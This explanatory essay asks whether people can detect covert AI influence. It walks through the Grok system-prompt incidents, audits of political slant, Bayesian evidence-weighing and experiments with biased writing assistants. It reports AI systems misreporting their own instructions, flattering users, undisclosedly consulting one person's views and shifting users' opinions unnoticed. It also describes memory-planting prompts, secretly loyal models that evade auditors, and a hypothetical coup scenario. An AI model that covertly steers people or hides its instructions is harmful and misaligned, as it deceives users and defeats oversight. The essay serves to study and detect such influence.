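# Can Humans Detect Covert AI Influence on Society, and What Would Count as Evidence?

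## What does it mean for an AI system to influence society covertly?

Covert AI influence is a change in what people believe or do that comes through an AI system and whose source or purpose is hidden from them. A chatbot might lean slightly towards one party across thousands of answers, or a shopping assistant towards one brand, without any single reply looking wrong. Such a lean could reach many people, since hundreds of millions interact with AI-generated content every day, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether anyone could notice and demonstrate the lean depends partly on psychology and partly on statistics.

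The best-known episode was clumsy. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Gold collected examples for CNN in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries*. One user had asked about a baseball player's earnings, and another about a video of a fish going down a toilet. A third had asked for an answer in the style of a pirate, and Grok kept to the subject for a few lines before switching to South African farm attacks in the same style. Users asked the same day whether Grok was "ok", and by late afternoon many of the replies had disappeared. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized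 modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message.

People noticed the behaviour at once, but finding the cause took longer, and asking Grok did not help. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) quotes one reply in which Grok blamed instructions from "my creators at xAI". In another, from Gold's collection, it denied being instructed to accept the theory as fact, and in a third it attributed the behaviour to a failure to change the subject. David Harris, who lectures on AI ethics at Berkeley, told CNN that either someone at the company had wanted Grok to hold certain views and had implemented this badly, or outsiders had fed it poisoned data. xAI's own explanation, that an edit had bypassed its review process, is closer to the first.

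A subtler version would stay on the topic and use true facts, but tilt the answer through which study comes first and which objection gets only half a sentence. Something nearer to this happened to Grok two months later. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters at the New York Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, the version of 16 May declined to answer without "neutral statistics", while the July version replied that the data pointed to the left. By 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social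 issues such as abortion, according to the passage of the Times report in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that users were already complaining of a rightward tilt by 8 July, but only a systematic comparison is likely to reveal a shift like the leftward one.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as changing what someone believes or does, by any means. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which openly uses argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Jones and Bergen admit that the border between the two may not be sharp, and they give the selective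 use of facts as a doubtful case. This makes the distinction hard to apply to a chatbot with a slight political lean, which would influence people mostly by selecting facts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, set a fairly demanding test for covert influence: the person is not aware of the influence, and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what had moved them. They hold that all manipulation is hidden in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the objection that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but easy to notice. Susser and colleagues answer that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. The philosopher Radim Belohrad answers instead that only the intent needs to be hidden. Belohrad's answer seems more useful for AI systems, because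 a user can know that an assistant is recommending a product without knowing who wanted it recommended. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user.

The intent that Susser and colleagues require is harder to apply to AI, because it is far from clear that software has any. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) focus on systems that manipulate people even though no designer meant them to. They treat covertness as a matter of degree and point out that it is hard to measure, since some people asked whether a system changed their behaviour will say yes because the question suggests it.

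The term "covert influence" avoids part of this difficulty because it requires only that something changes people while its source or purpose is hidden from them. It doesn't require intent, harm or a weakness to exploit. It therefore includes a sound argument that persuades a reader but comes from a program posing as a neighbour, because the reader is wrong about who is making the argument.

An influence is hidden when the people under it could not easily find it even if they looked. Microsoft (2026) found an example in "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Each button opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Someone who hovered over the link could have read the instruction, but hardly anyone who got a confident recommendation for the company weeks later would think of the button.

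An influence is merely undisclosed when nobody has told users about it but nobody is hiding it from them. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI had not announced this behaviour, and called it unintended when acknowledging it.

An influence is merely unnoticed when the information is public but nobody has put it together. Grok's drift in July was partly unnoticed in this sense. Musk had publicly complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, and xAI had committed in May to publishing its system prompts, but people lacked the comparison across 41 questions.

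### Where a slant could come from

A slant is a systematic tendency for an AI system's outputs to favour one side, product or actor, and it is visible only across many outputs. It has four possible sources, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The first is a company that steers its own model. Grok's system prompts document this about as well as an outsider could hope. The Times could switch the old prompts in and out and watch the answers change, and the business version of Grok, which runs without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. But the reporters didn't test whether the answers changed any user's opinion.

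A third party can also use someone else's model, or tamper with it. Such use is well documented. Bengio and colleagues list attempts to shift political opinions and to extract money or sensitive information. They add that AI providers who investigated such operations found little sign that people shared the output widely, and that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Both findings cover only what somebody caught. Attempts to tamper with a model from the user's side are also documented. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found about 50 different memory-planting prompts from 31 real businesses, and traced the practice to free tools that anyone could install. Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations changed, and it reports that the prompts worked better on some assistants than on others and that some had stopped working.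 Bengio and colleagues judge that the practical feasibility of tampering with a model during its development "has not been established".

A model can also pick up aims in training. Carroll and colleagues explain how this could happen without anybody wanting it. Suppose that a video recommender is rewarded for the time people spend watching. If drawing a user into a very long series raises that time, because people dislike abandoning what they have begun, then the system's choices affect its reward through the user's psychology, which gives it an incentive to influence the user. The system may never act on that incentive, for lack of data or capability. One way to tell a learned aim from an accident is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep influencing the user. If it does, it is probably doing something like planning. The evidence for hidden aims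 of this sort comes from the laboratory, where, as Bengio and colleagues note, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives.

One special case is a secret loyalty, which is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government or a company executive. It fits more than one category, because the disposition is in the model but a person will usually have put it there. According to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, it is already possible to train simple versions into open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), and auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. The paper also cites a deployed model, Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views. Consulting a person's views falls far short of serving his interests, but it shows a model in public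 use giving one person special weight without telling its users.

The most alarming version is so far hypothetical. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually loyal systems run parts of an army. Each step is conceivable, but the full scenario requires AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published the paper in April 2025. Governments and armies would also have to deploy such systems in positions of power.

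The last source is unintended drift, which is thoroughly documented. In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was rolling back an update that had made ChatGPT overly sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products that developers had tuned to hold users' attention fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. A flattering chatbot changes what people think of their own ideas, even if nobody chose the direction of that change.

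### Five claims that are easy to run together

All four sources can produce the same slant, so a person who has found one has not yet found out who or what is behind it. "The AI is secretly manipulating us" bundles together five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Presence:** AI is involved.
- **Slant:** its outputs tilt.
- **Effect:** people or outcomes change.
- **Direction:** someone or something steers the tilt.
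- **Concealment:** the steering is hidden.

A hypothetical chatbot slightly favours rent control, and tenants, journalists and council staff use it to read up on housing policy. Their use of it establishes presence, and would do so even if the chatbot were even-handed.

Suppose a researcher asks the system 1,000 differently worded questions about rent control and it favours rent control 540 times. A system that settled each answer by tossing a coin would land that far from 500, in either direction, about once in eighty attempts, so chance is a poor explanation and there is good evidence of a slant. (It is less clear that 500 is the right baseline, because if the evidence really favours one side, an even split is itself a distortion.) The slant may still have no effect. Users may skim the answers for facts and keep their opinions, or a rival chatbot may lean the other way so that the two cancel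 out, a possibility that Jones and Bergen raise for persuasive AI in general.

Even if a careful experiment found that users came to like rent control more, anyone involved in building the chatbot may not have intended the tilt. The chatbot learned from text on the internet, and tenants may write more about rents than landlords do. In that case, effect is true but direction is false. If the company did write "present rent control favourably" into the system prompt, it may also have published the prompt. Direction would then be true but concealment false, even if few users read the prompt.

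The claims of presence, slant, effect, direction and concealment do not always depend on the ones before them. A company can secretly steer its model without changing anyone's views, which is direction and concealment without effect. Unintended drift can produce presence, slant and effect without direction or concealment, and it may still count as covert influence if users could not easily trace the change in their views to the chatbot. In the Grok episode of May 2025, presence and slant were clear within hours, and direction was confirmed when xAI admitted the edit. The edit had got past the company's own reviewers. If that counts as concealment, it lasted about a day, and nobody measured the effect.

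### Some necessary arithmetic

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 chatbots, 20 of which somebody has deliberately slanted. The base rate, meaning how common slanting is before anyone looks at a particular chatbot, is 2%. The test catches 18 of the 20 and misses 2, a false negative rate of 10%. It also flags 49 of the 980 unslanted chatbots, a false positive rate of 5%. Although these error rates sound low, only 18 of the 67 flagged chatbots are slanted, so the test's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) is about 27%. Anyone who concludes from the 5% false positive rate that a flagged chatbot is 95% certain to be slanted has confused the share of unslanted chatbots that are flagged (5%) with the share of flagged chatbots that are unslanted (73%).

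If 100 of the 1,000 chatbots had been slanted, the same test would have caught 90 and wrongly flagged 45, so its precision would have been 67%. The precision is different only because the base rate is; the test's likelihood ratio (how much more probable a flag is for a slanted chatbot than for an unslanted one) is still 18. Nobody has a reliable base rate for deliberate, hidden slants in real AI systems.

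Measuring an AI system's effect means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system's influence. Suppose support for rent control among a chatbot's users rises from 50% to 53% in a year when rents also went up, and that it would have reached 52% without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is then one point of the three-point rise. Carroll and colleagues object to measuring manipulation from a person's starting point for the same reason. People change without being manipulated, and an estimate has to allow for their "natural shifts". Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so researchers usually substitute a group of similar people, chosen at random, who did not use the system. A field experiment on stealth persuasion needs such a group as much as a laboratory study does.

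Studies also use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose people rate rent control from 0 to 100 and the SD is 25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are within 25 points of the average. A chatbot that raises the average by 2 points has an effect of 2/25, or 0.08 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a rise of 0.12 points is the same size of effect.

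An effect of 0.08 SD is too small for anyone to feel. If everyone shifted by that much, support that started at 50% would rise to about 53%, enough to decide a close referendum. If only one voter in ten used the chatbot, support across the electorate would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

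## What would count as evidence?

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this the "weak likelihood principle". Suppose a journalist suspects that the company behind the rent-control chatbot is secretly steering it. One answer in favour of rent control is weak evidence, because an unsteered chatbot would give such an answer nearly as often. An email in which a manager orders such answers is strong evidence, because hardly any innocent company would have one. People often ask only whether their suspicion would explain what they saw, but a suspicion of hidden steering can explain almost anything.

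### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule turns the test into arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

For a test with known error rates, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The auditor's test has a ratio of 18 because its rates are 90% and 5%. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

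Suppose the journalist starts with a 1% probability that the company secretly steers its chatbot towards rent control. Then a newspaper asks the chatbot 200 questions and finds a stronger lean than in rival products. The journalist thinks this result had a 50% chance of happening if the company steers and a 10% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 5. A blogger reports the same lean, and the journalist counts this as another ratio of 5. Finally, a former employee says that managers asked for answers friendly to rent control. The journalist gives this a 20% chance if the company steers and a 2% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 10. Multiplying the odds by each ratio takes them from 1:99 to 5:99, then 25:99, then 250:99, so the probability rises from 1% to about 5%, 20% and 72%.

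Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know whether the company steers, learning one observation doesn't change how likely the other is. If the blogger reused the newspaper's answers, the blog post would report the same lean whether or not the company steers. Its ratio is then 1, the final odds are 50:99, and the probability is about 34% rather than the journalist's 72%. In practice, independence is often partial. Two newspapers might write their own questions but both start because of the same viral screenshot, in which case the right answer is between 34% and 72%.

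The result also depends heavily on the inputs, which are all guesses here. With a prior of 0.1%, the same three independent observations give 20%, and with a prior of 10% they give 97%. If the likelihood ratios were 2, 2 and 3, the original 1% would rise only to 11%. People with very different priors can still agree on how strong a piece of evidence is if the likelihoods are based on something other than opinion. An audit with measured error rates is therefore more useful in an argument than a striking anecdote.

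"The hypothesis is false" also covers many situations. The chatbot may have absorbed a lean from its training text, it may flatter its users, or the tester may have been unlucky with the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and the case for covert influence depends mostly on ruling out such alternatives. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve people's posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. The families' slants were largely similar, perhaps because their makers trained them on much the same internet text. A lean that every rival chatbot shares, however large, is therefore poor evidence that one particular company is steering.

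### Which evidence bears on which claim

Few observations are equally good evidence of presence, slant, effect, direction and concealment. Someone might be 95% sure that a slant exists, and think there is a 50% chance that anyone is steering it if it does and a 50% chance that the steering is hidden if there is any. They should then give all three together a probability of only about 24%. More evidence of the slant alone would raise this to 25% at most.

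| Evidence | Claims it mainly supports | Innocent rival explanation | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, logs, internal documents | Presence and direction, sometimes concealment | A draft that nobody used, a sales pitch, an instruction with an unforeseen side effect | Run the system with and without the instruction |
| Insiders' testimony | Direction and concealment | A grudge, boasting, a partial view of the company | Find a second insider or a document |
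| Paired audit | Slant, and direction if only the instructions differ | Shared training data, flattery of the questioner, chance among many comparisons | Test rival systems and vary the questioner's apparent views |
| Abrupt change at a model update | Slant, with some support for direction | A news event on the same day, a side effect of an unrelated change | Compare systems that did not change |
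| Stronger effects where exposure is greater | Effect | Users' own demand: people who already agree use the system more | Measure opinions before exposure |
| Randomised removal of the system | Effect | Chance, or people dropping out unevenly | Repeat the experiment and track dropouts |
| A tilt that benefits one actor | Weak support for direction | The actor is popular, or somebody was bound to benefit | Name the beneficiary before looking |

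Written instructions are usually the best evidence of direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied "Explain this post", a feature with which Grok adds context to other people's posts on X. They ran X's published implementation on human-written posts about abortion. Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions. Tracing it to the guideline gives good evidence that an instruction steers the slant, whereas the rest of the audit would have supported little more than the slant itself. Whoever wrote the guideline may still have had another purpose. Concealment doesn't describe this case well, since X had released the implementation.

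Other records establish only the presence of AI. In April 2023 an anonymous researcher found thousands of Twitter accounts that had posted "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content", a stock refusal from ChatGPT. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, treat such posts as evidence that somebody was using language models deceptively, but the posts don't reveal who. AI companies can search their own records for more evidence. According to Just Security, OpenAI reported that Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation, had used its models to translate articles and turn them into social media posts. That establishes the presence of AI in an operation already known to be covert, but not how many readers changed their minds.

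Internal documents can be evidence of both direction and concealment. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about AI-driven influence operations. A company that runs covert propaganda is much more likely to have plans for it in its files than a company that doesn't. The company may still exaggerate in those plans, because a company that sells influence wants customers to think it works. Goldstein and Lohn make the same point about testimony, noting that public relations firms that run deceptive campaigns may claim to use language models to look up to date. Insider testimony is strongest when the insider loses something by giving it.

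A chatbot's contradictory accounts of itself are weak evidence. In May 2025, for example, Grok's replies both attributed its behavior to its instructions and denied that it had those instructions. Neither account was much more likely to appear if it was true than if it was false, so both had likelihood ratios close to 1.

A paired audit puts the same questions to two versions of a system, or to one system at two times, and compares the answers. The New York Times did this when it tested Grok under successive system prompts. When only the instructions differ, training data cannot explain a difference in the answers. An audit of a single version cannot rule out training data, and sycophancy can also mislead the tester. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing evidence that AI systems can have manipulative effects through sycophancy. A system may lean towards tenants when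 asked a question as a tenant would phrase it, and towards landlords when asked as a landlord would. A tester who only asks as a tenant would then mistake the system's agreement with the user for a fixed bias towards tenants.

Chance is perhaps the most common alternative explanation for apparent bias. If a tester checks 20 unrelated topics and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an even-handed chatbot will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Finding one topic on which a chatbot seems biased is therefore almost as likely when the chatbot is even-handed as when it is biased, so the tester also has to count the topics that raised no alarm.

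### Sudden changes and the news

An abrupt change is stronger evidence than a gradual one because fewer other events could explain it, though a single large event still could. Andrejevic and Graham (2024), in *Tech billionaire Elon Musk’s social media posts have had a ‘sudden boost’*, compared engagement with Musk's posts on X to engagement with those of other prominent political accounts between January and October 2024. They found an abrupt increase shortly after 13 July. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and views of the others by 57%. Relative to the comparison accounts, Musk's views rose by about half, his retweets by about a third, and his likes by about a quarter.

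On 13 July a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. The comparison accounts help to control for the general surge of interest in politics, but not for interest in Musk in particular, who had just become a much bigger part of the story. A change in X's ranking system should probably have lifted Musk's posts about rockets as well as those about the election, so splitting the posts by subject would help to distinguish between the explanations. Andrejevic and Graham concede that nobody can be sure without access to the company's workings.

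They also mention reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023, after one did worse than a similar post by Joe Biden. Those reports belong in the prior, because they make it more likely that X would do such a thing again, whether or not the numbers changed in July 2024.

### Exposure and removal

If a system changes opinions, people who use it more should usually change more. But a link between use and opinion doesn't prove persuasion, because people choose how much to use the system. Tenants who like hearing the case for rent control may return to a chatbot that makes it, and heavier users would then support rent control more even if the chatbot had persuaded no one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI content tends to persuade people more when their interactions with the system are longer and more personal. Longer use could make the content more persuasive,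 or receptive people could stay longer.

*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) came out of a workshop of investigators and researchers. Its four questions are a good checklist for a claim that AI influence had an effect. Can anyone reliably detect the AI content? What was the baseline? Is the setting controlled, like a hospital that records when doctors use AI, or sprawling, like an election? What else could have caused the change? The last question can be hard to answer. After an evacuation, officials can count who stayed and who left, but some people stayed because they never received the order, misunderstood it or couldn't afford to go. A misleading AI answer would be one more possible cause. When Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, only nine claimed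 to measure any impact, all of them in one-off laboratory experiments. Later work has improved on that.

Random assignment addresses most rival explanations at once, because news, prior opinions and personal taste then differ between the groups only by chance. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the best example so far on a live platform. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

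Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their answers shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by a modest 2.9 points, according to a summary by Graham, who co-wrote the study of Musk's posts. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

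Taking the algorithm away from people who already used it had no comparable effect on their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch, so their chronological feed carried some of the same material. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because this half of the experiment had 3,759 participants and the other half had 1,206. The two halves also contained different people, who had ended up on different feeds before the study, and this may account for part of the asymmetry.

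If researchers test an AI system's influence by turning it off and opinions don't move, the system may never have influenced anyone, or its influence may have persisted after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, replacing the platforms' algorithmic feeds had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which had seemed reassuring about algorithms in general. That result is less reassuring if removing an algorithm often fails to undo its effects. Introducing the system to people who have never used it is a cleaner test, but such people are getting harder to find for popular chatbots.

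None of this establishes that the tilt was deliberate. The algorithmic feed also raised engagement with X by 0.14 SD, so a company trying only to hold users' attention might have produced the same tilt.

### Why "who benefits?" proves little

Almost every slant benefits somebody. A chatbot that leans towards rent control helps tenants' groups, and one that leans against it helps landlords. Because a beneficiary is nearly certain to exist whether or not anyone is steering the chatbot, finding one is almost no evidence of steering (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

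Suppose a shopping assistant recommends kettles from 20 equally popular brands. Even an unsteered assistant will recommend some brand most often, so the existence of a top brand is no evidence that any brand is paying. It is evidence if a sceptic names one brand in advance and that brand comes first. This would happen one time in 20 with an unsteered assistant and perhaps 80% of the time if the brand were paying, which makes the result 16 times as likely with payment as without. If the brand were instead the market leader and would come first half the time anyway, the result would be only 1.6 times as likely.

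Asking who benefits could be misleading in the case of X's feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the feed algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. The rightward tilt suits Musk's politics, and he may have kept or strengthened it, but nobody can tell whether he did from the benefit alone.

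During the 2016 American election, young Macedonians ran a wave of fake news sites. Goldstein and Lohn recall interviews with some of the operators, which showed that they were after money in a struggling economy. Because the stories were political, a reader who asked which politicians they helped would have looked for a political sponsor instead.

A benefit is better evidence of covert influence the narrower and more unusual it is. Training data, user demand or an engagement target could each lead a model to favour the political right. They are much less likely to explain why Grok 4 looked up the opinions of one businessman, Elon Musk, before answering in July 2025, although even in this case xAI said the behaviour was unintended.

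### When finding nothing is evidence

If finding evidence for a hypothesis would make it more probable, looking and finding none must make it less probable. This is because the probability before anyone looks is a weighted average of what it will be if they find something and what it will be if they don't. Earl Warren, later governor of California, reasoned the opposite way in February 1942, when he testified at a congressional hearing about the supposed danger from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage so far, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested a coordinated attack to come. Eliezer Yudkowsky rebuts this argument in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. A secret organisation might well hold back for a while, but a lack of sabotage is more probable still if there is no organisation.

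When a search for covert influence finds nothing, the probability of such influence falls by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to detect it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is steering its chatbot. An auditor's test, which catches 90% of steered chatbots and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, finds nothing. That result has a 10% chance if the chatbot is steered and a 95% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 and lowers the probability from 20% to under 3%.

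Now suppose that the company is good at hiding any slant, so the same test would catch one only 20% of the time. The ratio for a clean result is then 80/95, or 0.84, and the probability drops only to 17%. A clean result is now only weak evidence that there is no slant. Ten clean results from independent audits would bring the probability down to about 4%. Ten runs of the same questions wouldn't, because whatever hid the slant in one run would hide it in the others.

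If the test flagged steered chatbots only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flagged unsteered ones, a clean result would not be evidence either way. A clean result would be evidence of steering only if steered chatbots passed more often than unsteered ones. That could happen if the company had obtained the auditor's questions and trained the chatbot to give perfectly balanced answers to them, but someone who suspected this would need some evidence for it.

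Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay objected that there were more than two possibilities. Warren might have been comparing a disciplined organisation with scattered saboteurs, and the quiet does favour the disciplined organisation in that comparison. Suppose the 20% probability of steering is made up of 10% for careless steering, which the audit would catch nine times in ten, and 10% for careful steering, which it would catch one time in five. After a clean audit, careless steering falls to about 1% and careful steering to about 9%. Careful steering is now eight times as probable as careless steering, but the total probability of steering has fallen from 20% to about 11%. Somebody who notices only the change in the ratio will feel that the clean audit has confirmed a cunning opponent, when it has made the existence of any opponent less likely.

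All of this assumes that someone has looked, because if nobody has audited a system, the lack of any finding is about equally probable whether or not the system is covertly influencing people. Searches also differ in what they can detect. Goldstein and Lohn suggest that if propagandists tell an interviewer they don't use language models, this is likely stronger evidence of non-use than a failure to spot AI-written text on social media, because people who run a campaign know which tools they use and detectors often miss machine text. Likewise, an AI company learns little from finding no trace of an operation in its own records if the operators could have downloaded a model and run it themselves.

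### What to write down beforehand

Investigators can avoid Warren's mistake by deciding what would count against their suspicion before they see the results. Gauthier and colleagues did this formally by registering their experiment in the American Economic Association's public registry. They also combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index, so that a chance result on one question could not determine the conclusion. A journalist or an ordinary user can do this less formally by writing down the criteria in advance and dating the page.

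The sheet should name the system, the actor supposed to be steering it, the direction of the tilt and the people whose opinions are supposed to have changed. It should fix the questions, the number of comparisons and the rival systems to test alongside. Then it should list results that would be awkward for the suspicion. For the rent-control chatbot, these might be:

- **Timing.** The lean was there before the update that supposedly introduced it, or rival chatbots changed in the same month.
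- **Instructions.** The lean is just as strong in a version that runs without the company's standing instructions.
- **Flattery.** The lean disappears when the questioner sounds like a landlord.
- **Effect.** People randomly assigned to use the chatbot for a month end up with the same views on rent control as people who weren't.

Each result would count against a different claim. The last would not count against direction, and a lean that survives without the standing instructions could still come from deliberate training. It therefore helps to write down how probable each result is if the chatbot is steered and if it isn't. Suppose the journalist, who had reached 34% after discounting the copied blog post, thinks the timing result has a 30% chance if the company is steering and a 90% chance if it isn't, and gives the same figures for the instructions result. If both results occur and are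 independent, the odds of steering fall by a factor of nine and the probability falls to about 5%. If the journalist is unwilling to write down any number that would cause such a fall, the suspicion is probably what later sections call self-sealing, meaning that its holder counts every possible observation in its favour.

The predictions should not be too crude either. Someone who suspected xAI of pushing Grok to the right in 2025 might have predicted that every answer would move that way. Some answers moved left, which would have refuted the prediction even though xAI was rewriting Grok's instructions. The Times report, as quoted by FlowingData, treated those answers as a sign that Musk's control over the chatbot was limited. A prediction about the average answer, or about the subjects Musk had complained about, would have been a fairer test of the hypothesis.

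Before an audit, investigators also need to write down how they might explain away a clean result and how they would test that explanation. For example, the company may have recognised the auditor and switched the slant off. To test this, a few dozen volunteers could ask the same questions from their ordinary accounts over several weeks. If their answers show no slant either, the explanation becomes much less plausible.

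## Do people notice when an AI system is influencing them?

In experiments so far, people mostly haven't noticed when an AI system was influencing them, though what they miss varies. People who write with a slanted autocomplete tool know that AI is involved but tend to miss the slant. Chatbot users may see a product recommendation without realising that it is an advertisement. Web forum users may know that a comment changed their mind but not that a machine wrote it.

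### Biased autocomplete

The best evidence on slant comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants wrote a short essay on a contested question. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour the tests, and could press the tab key to insert them. A third read the AI's arguments as a static list before writing. Everyone then answered a survey, which Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* mixed the question of interest with unrelated ones so that people would not guess the purpose.

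On a five-point scale, people who had seen the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The static list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments themselves explain only part of the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who never accepted a suggested word.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers recorded opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. People who wrote with the slanted tool moved towards its position, and the control group didn't.

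Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Earlier experiments with biased search rankings found a similar lack of awareness. The survey item is somewhat imprecise, because a person can find a suggestion reasonable but not balanced. Still, one might have expected participants to notice the shift in their views, because an average of half a point could mean that half of them moved a whole step, for example from "not sure" to leaning yes.

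In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the tool was biased, and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither group's views shifted measurably less than those of participants who were told nothing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised", since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. A general warning may fail because it doesn't identify which sentences are influencing people or which arguments the tool left out. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so some of the shift may fade.

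This work follows an experiment with 1,506 people, reported by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Participants answered the question "Is social media good for society?" in a mock Reddit discussion, some of them with an assistant built on GPT-3. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue one side. Because its suggestions would otherwise shift towards the view of a writer who strongly disagreed, they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in the survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was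 possible. A milder slant in a commercial product would probably shift opinions less, and would be harder to notice.

### From producing ideas to judging them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's opinions can shift even when they reject every suggestion an AI assistant makes. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session, pausing wherever a suggestion had appeared and asking what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment.

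People normally start writing an opinion by searching their memory for something to say. The assistant interrupted that search because its suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, when writers are thinking. One participant said of these moments, "I'm reading the sentence," instead of thinking about what to write. The writer then asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?", which takes more effort to answer. Participants generally accepted text if it read well and they agreed with it, or if it at least didn't contradict their views. They then reworded it and added examples from their own lives, so the idea came to feel like theirs.

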